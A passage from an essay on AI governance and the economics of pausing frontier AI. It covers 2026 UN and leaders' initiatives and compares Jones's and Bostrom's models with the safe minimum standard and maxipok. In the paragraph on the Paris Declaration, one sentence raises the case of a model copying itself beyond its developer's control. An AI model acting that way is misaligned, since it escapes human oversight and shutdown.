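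The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The campaigners had hoped it would lead a worldwide consultation and summarise clear, verifiable red lines in an outcome document. At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common ways to test systems and assign responsibility, and for a pledge on child safety. The next session is in May 2027.

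Some officials have taken up the campaign's language. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026). National leaders have mostly asked for something milder. Two weeks later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before deployment and ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Those states could decide to stop a model, but the call would not require them to.

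By 25 September, 26 countries had joined the leaders' call, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report. The United States and China were not among them. President Trump told the General Assembly that week that his country would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

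The United States does not oppose every form of cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. An agreement to share information about accidents is much easier for rivals to accept than a ban, because neither side has to give up a capability.

On 9 November, nine national leaders and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This is close to the Global Call's example about systems that nobody can shut down, but the signatories did not prohibit such systems. A model that has copied itself elsewhere may also no longer be within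 its developer's control.

The Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026 will almost certainly pass without an agreement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His target date is almost 11 months after the Global Call's deadline, and a risk-management framework need not forbid anything. The campaigners' timetable was more modest than their headline demand. For the end of 2026, they envisaged either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them.

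Negotiations have not begun even on lethal autonomous weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in a speech on 24 November, Guterres again urged a binding treaty on these weapons and said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Of the campaign's examples, the nuclear red line may have the best prospects, because Washington and Beijing already accept the principle and no company's product depends on crossing it.

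## What stopping would cost, and one decision under each rule

Ciriacy-Wantrup expected his standard to cost little if people acted early, and the campaigners for AI red lines expect safe innovation to continue. The cost of stopping frontier AI development depends on what stops and for how long. A developer might hold back one model for a month, governments might halt all frontier development for a few years, or a treaty might end it permanently.

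### Holding back one model

Bishop counted only the extra cost of getting oil from somewhere else as the cost of protecting the condor. By the same reasoning, when one AI model is held back, society loses only the difference in value between that model and the best one people can still use. If rivals are three months behind, users wait about three months for something as good. The developer may lose far more, because customers who leave may not come back, but much of that revenue goes to its rivals, so society doesn't lose it.

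In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any developer's lead is only a few months, so a company acting alone could not gain much time for safety work.

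If every developer pauses, users have no substitute. The cost then depends on how much good the missing AI would have done.

### Faster growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could raise the growth of consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year. In his first model, each year of using it carries the same risk δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI as long as

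v(c) ≤ g/δ

where g is the growth rate with AI and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States that value is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10. Society should then use AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society would use AI for 40 years, consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be one in three. When γ is 2, extra consumption cannot raise well-being above a fixed ceiling. Society would stop after 4.5 years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a total risk of 4 per cent. If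 δ is 2 per cent, society should never start using AI in either case. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and do not estimate the real danger.

His second model is closer to a choice between going ahead and a permanent ban. AI now carries a single risk of extinction at the start, and society either accepts that risk or never uses AI. With Jones's figures and γ equal to 2, total welfare is

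U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

in years of present consumption per person, where m is the yearly death rate. Without AI, m is 1 per cent and g is 2 per cent, so U is 325. With AI, g is 10 per cent and U is about 342. A permanent ban therefore costs about 17 years of consumption, or 4.9 per cent of 342, and AI is worth using if the risk of extinction is below 4.9 per cent. When γ is 3, the cut-off falls to 1.9 per cent. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the cut-off would be only 7.1 per cent for a γ of 2, because of the ceiling on well-being.

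Longer lives affect the cut-off much more than higher consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, U rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29 per cent. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction are in the same units, whereas extra consumption soon loses its value. Giving more weight to the future pushes the cut-off towards zero if lives don't get longer, because society has more to lose, but can push it above 90 per cent if they do, because every later generation would live longer too.

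Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended it to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had affected the results for pauses, and that some pause is in fact the best choice in certain cases.

### A risky operation

Bostrom's paper, which considers only people who are already alive, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient will die without it, just as about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits for superintelligence.

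In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, it cures ageing and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance of failure, which is true when x is below about 97 per cent.

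The 97 per cent figure depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. With a yearly discount of 3 per cent, which Bostrom also considers, his formula gives a cut-off of about 44 per cent. He also allows for people who value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, but his preferred figure for this effect would lower the 97 per cent only to about 93.

We can use the same model to work out how long to wait. If safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. During each year of waiting, 2.5 per cent of people die, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting loses about 2 per cent of people. Cutting a 19 per cent risk by a tenth saves about the same share in expectation. Someone who starts with a risk of 50 per cent should therefore wait about nine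 years, and someone who starts with 10 per cent should not wait at all.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest in the weeks and months after a system capable of superintelligence first exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and to slow down later. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. The best pause is often a few months or a few years.

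People would lose less by waiting if they could get longer lives in another way, just as protecting the condor cost less if oil was available elsewhere. Bostrom calculates that if doctors were confident they could slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now.

### Whose lives, and whose consent

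The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper counts only the living and mostly ignores what they want beyond their own well-being, though many of them care about future generations. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

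In reply to similar criticism on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, though he thinks it could be one voice in a "moral parliament". In a preface he adds that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside because the paper was already long.

Häggström's demand for consent is reasonable, but it doesn't show that waiting is neutral. An old or sick person who would accept the gamble may die during a pause that others chose. Bostrom points out that such people should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy should.

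The more basic weakness is that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones does the same, and he says many people would want to be more cautious about extinction. People who share Parfit's view that the death of everyone is far worse than the death of almost everyone would be more cautious.

Under maxipok, ordinary deaths do not count unless they affect humanity's prospects, so delay does much less harm. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would be a twenty-fifth of the death rate on which Bostrom's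 results are based. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### A year's delay and a permanent ban

Each cut-off in these models is also the share of a successful launch's value that people would give up under a permanent ban. Putting a one-year delay into the same equations shows how much less they would give up by waiting.

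| Model | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, faster growth only | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Jones, faster growth and half the death rate | 0.6% | 29% |
| Bostrom, 3 per cent discount | 2.4% | 44% |
| Bostrom, no discount | 2.4% | 97% |

Jones's rows use a γ of 2. Each percentage is a share of the value of launching at once and succeeding. It is also roughly the number of percentage points by which the delay or ban would have to lower the chance of catastrophe to be worthwhile. By this measure, the claim that a ban would be ruinous is a weak argument against a one-year pause.

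However, a pause can do harm beyond the delay itself. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. These effects may raise the risk of catastrophe as well as add to the losses from pausing, and they matter more for a government-imposed pause than for one a leading company chooses.

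A temporary pause may also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, so they would personally benefit from waiting a few more decades. By then, a new group has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it if a single international body controls the timing. An agreement strict enough to stop rivals is therefore also the kind most likely to turn a pause that does little harm into a much more harmful ban.

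### Compared with defence and public health

Bishop attributes to Ciriacy-Wantrup the yardstick of a country's spending on defence and public health. It suits a danger of unknown probability, because countries pay for armies every year without calculating the chance of an invasion.

The Levy Institute's *The Real Cost of War* puts the American military budget at about a trillion dollars, roughly 3.5 per cent of the economy or $2,900 per person. For a public health comparison, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 per cent of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

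Jones then asks how much the living should spend to make AI safer, assuming that development continues. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His main example assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

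Nobody knows these values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, more than twice the military budget, and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

Spending 1 per cent of GDP on safety easily passes Ciriacy-Wantrup's test, because it would cost less than a third of the military budget. A general pause may not pass. In the growth-only version of Jones's earlier model, a year's delay costs each person about 0.65 years of consumption, or $26,000, which equals about nine years of military spending per person. If AI would raise growth only from 2 to 3 per cent, the cost falls to about $8,000, or less than three years of military spending. The assumption that early protection is cheap holds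 for safety work and short delays to single models. It may fail for a pause in the whole field, most clearly if AI is as useful as its developers hope.

A pause that fails the test can still be right, because even $26,000 is far less than the $100,000 that avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth. The yardstick is what a society has been willing to bear, which can change quickly. In 2026 President Trump asked for a 50 per cent increase in the military budget, or about $4,000 more per household.

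### One decision under three rules

In the following cases, 100 stands for the welfare that people now alive can expect if AI development goes ahead and nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe destroys all of it. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real model's risk.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added by going ahead | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cost of stopping | 2 | 2 | 40 |
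| Risk added by stopping | None | 1.5% | None |
| Expected value for the living | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Safe minimum standard | Stop, if society can tolerate a cost of 2 | Society should stop, but one firm cannot secure the standard | Going ahead is allowed if society finds a cost of 40 intolerable |
| Maxipok | Stop | Go ahead | Stop |

In Case 1, people can expect 99 if development goes ahead and 98 if it stops. An analyst who counts only the living would accept the risk for the surplus of 1. Under the safe minimum standard (SMS), society stops development if it can bear the loss of 2, regardless of the surplus. Under maxipok, society also stops, because stopping gives a better chance of avoiding catastrophe and the loss of 2 is not part of the comparison.

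The analyst disagrees with a follower of maxipok mainly about whose welfare counts. If counting future generations adds more than another 100 to what a catastrophe would destroy, the expected loss from going ahead exceeds 2, and ordinary weighing also favours stopping. The analyst disagrees with a follower of the safe minimum standard about how large a surplus must be before society accepts an irreversible risk, and they would still disagree about this if everyone agreed on whose welfare to count.

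A cost of 2 corresponds to a delay of about ten months in Bostrom's model. In Jones's model, it corresponds to about three years if AI halves the death rate and about 13 years if AI only speeds up growth. Two economists who accept the same rule may therefore disagree about whether a pause is tolerable or far too long.

In Case 2, one firm decides whether to stop, and less careful rivals take the lead if it does. The risk is 1 per cent if it goes ahead and 1.5 per cent if it stops, so going ahead is the better choice under maxipok. Developers use this argument to justify their competitor clauses. Several firms may reason this way about one another, and then they all carry on even if they would prefer that everyone stopped.

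The SMS is a rule for society. It does not require the firm to go ahead, but the firm can't meet it alone while its rivals continue. Vaughn records that Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted the standard to be "the base level for international action" and believed that meeting it "benefits many nations and harms none". That is too optimistic for AI, because the leading country would have to give up an advantage.

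An agreement that stopped every developer would remove the extra 1.5 per cent and turn Case 2 back into Case 1. With these numbers, pausing alone is the better choice under maxipok if it has more than a one in three chance of bringing about such an agreement.

In Case 3, the living lose an expected 0.01 from going ahead and 40 from stopping. Maxipok still favours stopping. Ordinary weighing would favour it only if future generations were worth at least about 4,000 times as much as everyone alive. Bostrom's conservative estimate of future lives is easily large enough, but Thorstad's estimate of about 5 billion is far too small, and if he is right, the case for stopping fails.

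Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democratic government cannot base its policy on arguments of this kind, because those arguments would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Bishop's cost exception avoids the problem because it lifts the limit when the sacrifice is too great.

But it should not give way automatically. A cost of 40 is close to that of a permanent ban in Bostrom's model with discounting, and a shorter halt might achieve most of the safety at a cost of 2. A thorough decision process for AI would therefore need to check for a reasonable alternative, as the Endangered Species Committee ordinarily does.

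The decision under maxipok in Case 3 would also change if the loss of 40 indirectly raised existential risk, for example through war, by just over 0.01 percentage points.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

The cases give exact numbers for the risk, but the SMS was meant for decisions where the risk is uncertain. Suppose the risk from going ahead in Case 1 could be anything from 0.1 to 5 per cent. An analyst who counts only the living needs to know whether it is above or below 2 per cent, and has no way to find out. Stopping is still the right choice under the SMS, because a cost of 2 is tolerable whatever the risk. It is also the right choice under maxipok, provided that going ahead adds some risk and stopping adds none.

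The comparison in Case 2 is much more sensitive to errors in the risk estimates. If the true risks could be half or twice the stated ones, going ahead might add 2 per cent and stopping 0.75 per cent, or going ahead might add 0.5 per cent and stopping 3 per cent. Someone who follows maxipok has to guess which is larger. Under the SMS, the firm would bear the burden of showing that its restraint makes the world more dangerous.

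In Case 3, the exact risk makes little difference to people alive today. Even if it were 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, the expected loss from going ahead would be 1, far below the 40 that stopping would cost. Society needs to know the size of that cost, but estimates of it vary between models as much as experts' estimates of the risk do.

### Both games at once

In the insurance game, protection works but the danger may never arise. Case 1 has this form when the probability is unknown. Stopping brings a loss of 2 whether or not the danger arises, and going ahead brings a loss of either 100 or nothing. Stopping is the better choice under both minimax loss and minimax regret.

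In the lottery game, the danger is certain but the protection may not work. AI fits this game if dangerous systems are coming and one country or company doesn't know whether its own restraint would prevent a catastrophe. If restraint works, the loss is 2 from stopping and 100 from going ahead. If a rival causes the catastrophe anyway, the loss is 100 for both choices. The worst outcome is therefore the same for both, as with the comet and the dam, so minimax loss gives no reason to stop. Minimax regret still favours stopping, because the largest regret from stopping is at most 2, compared with 98 from going ahead.

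The lottery game also gives a reason against stopping AI development. Ageing is as certain as the disease in that game, and superintelligence, like the endangered species, may or may not provide a cure. A ban that nobody could ever lift would permanently rule out that possible cure, much as extinction would. So the economic argument for preserving a species for what it may provide also supports keeping the option of advanced AI open.

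A temporary halt keeps that option for humanity, but not for the people who die before the halt ends. The comparison with a species also fails in an important way, because keeping the condor alive might require society to give up some oil, but the condor could not wipe out the people who saved it.
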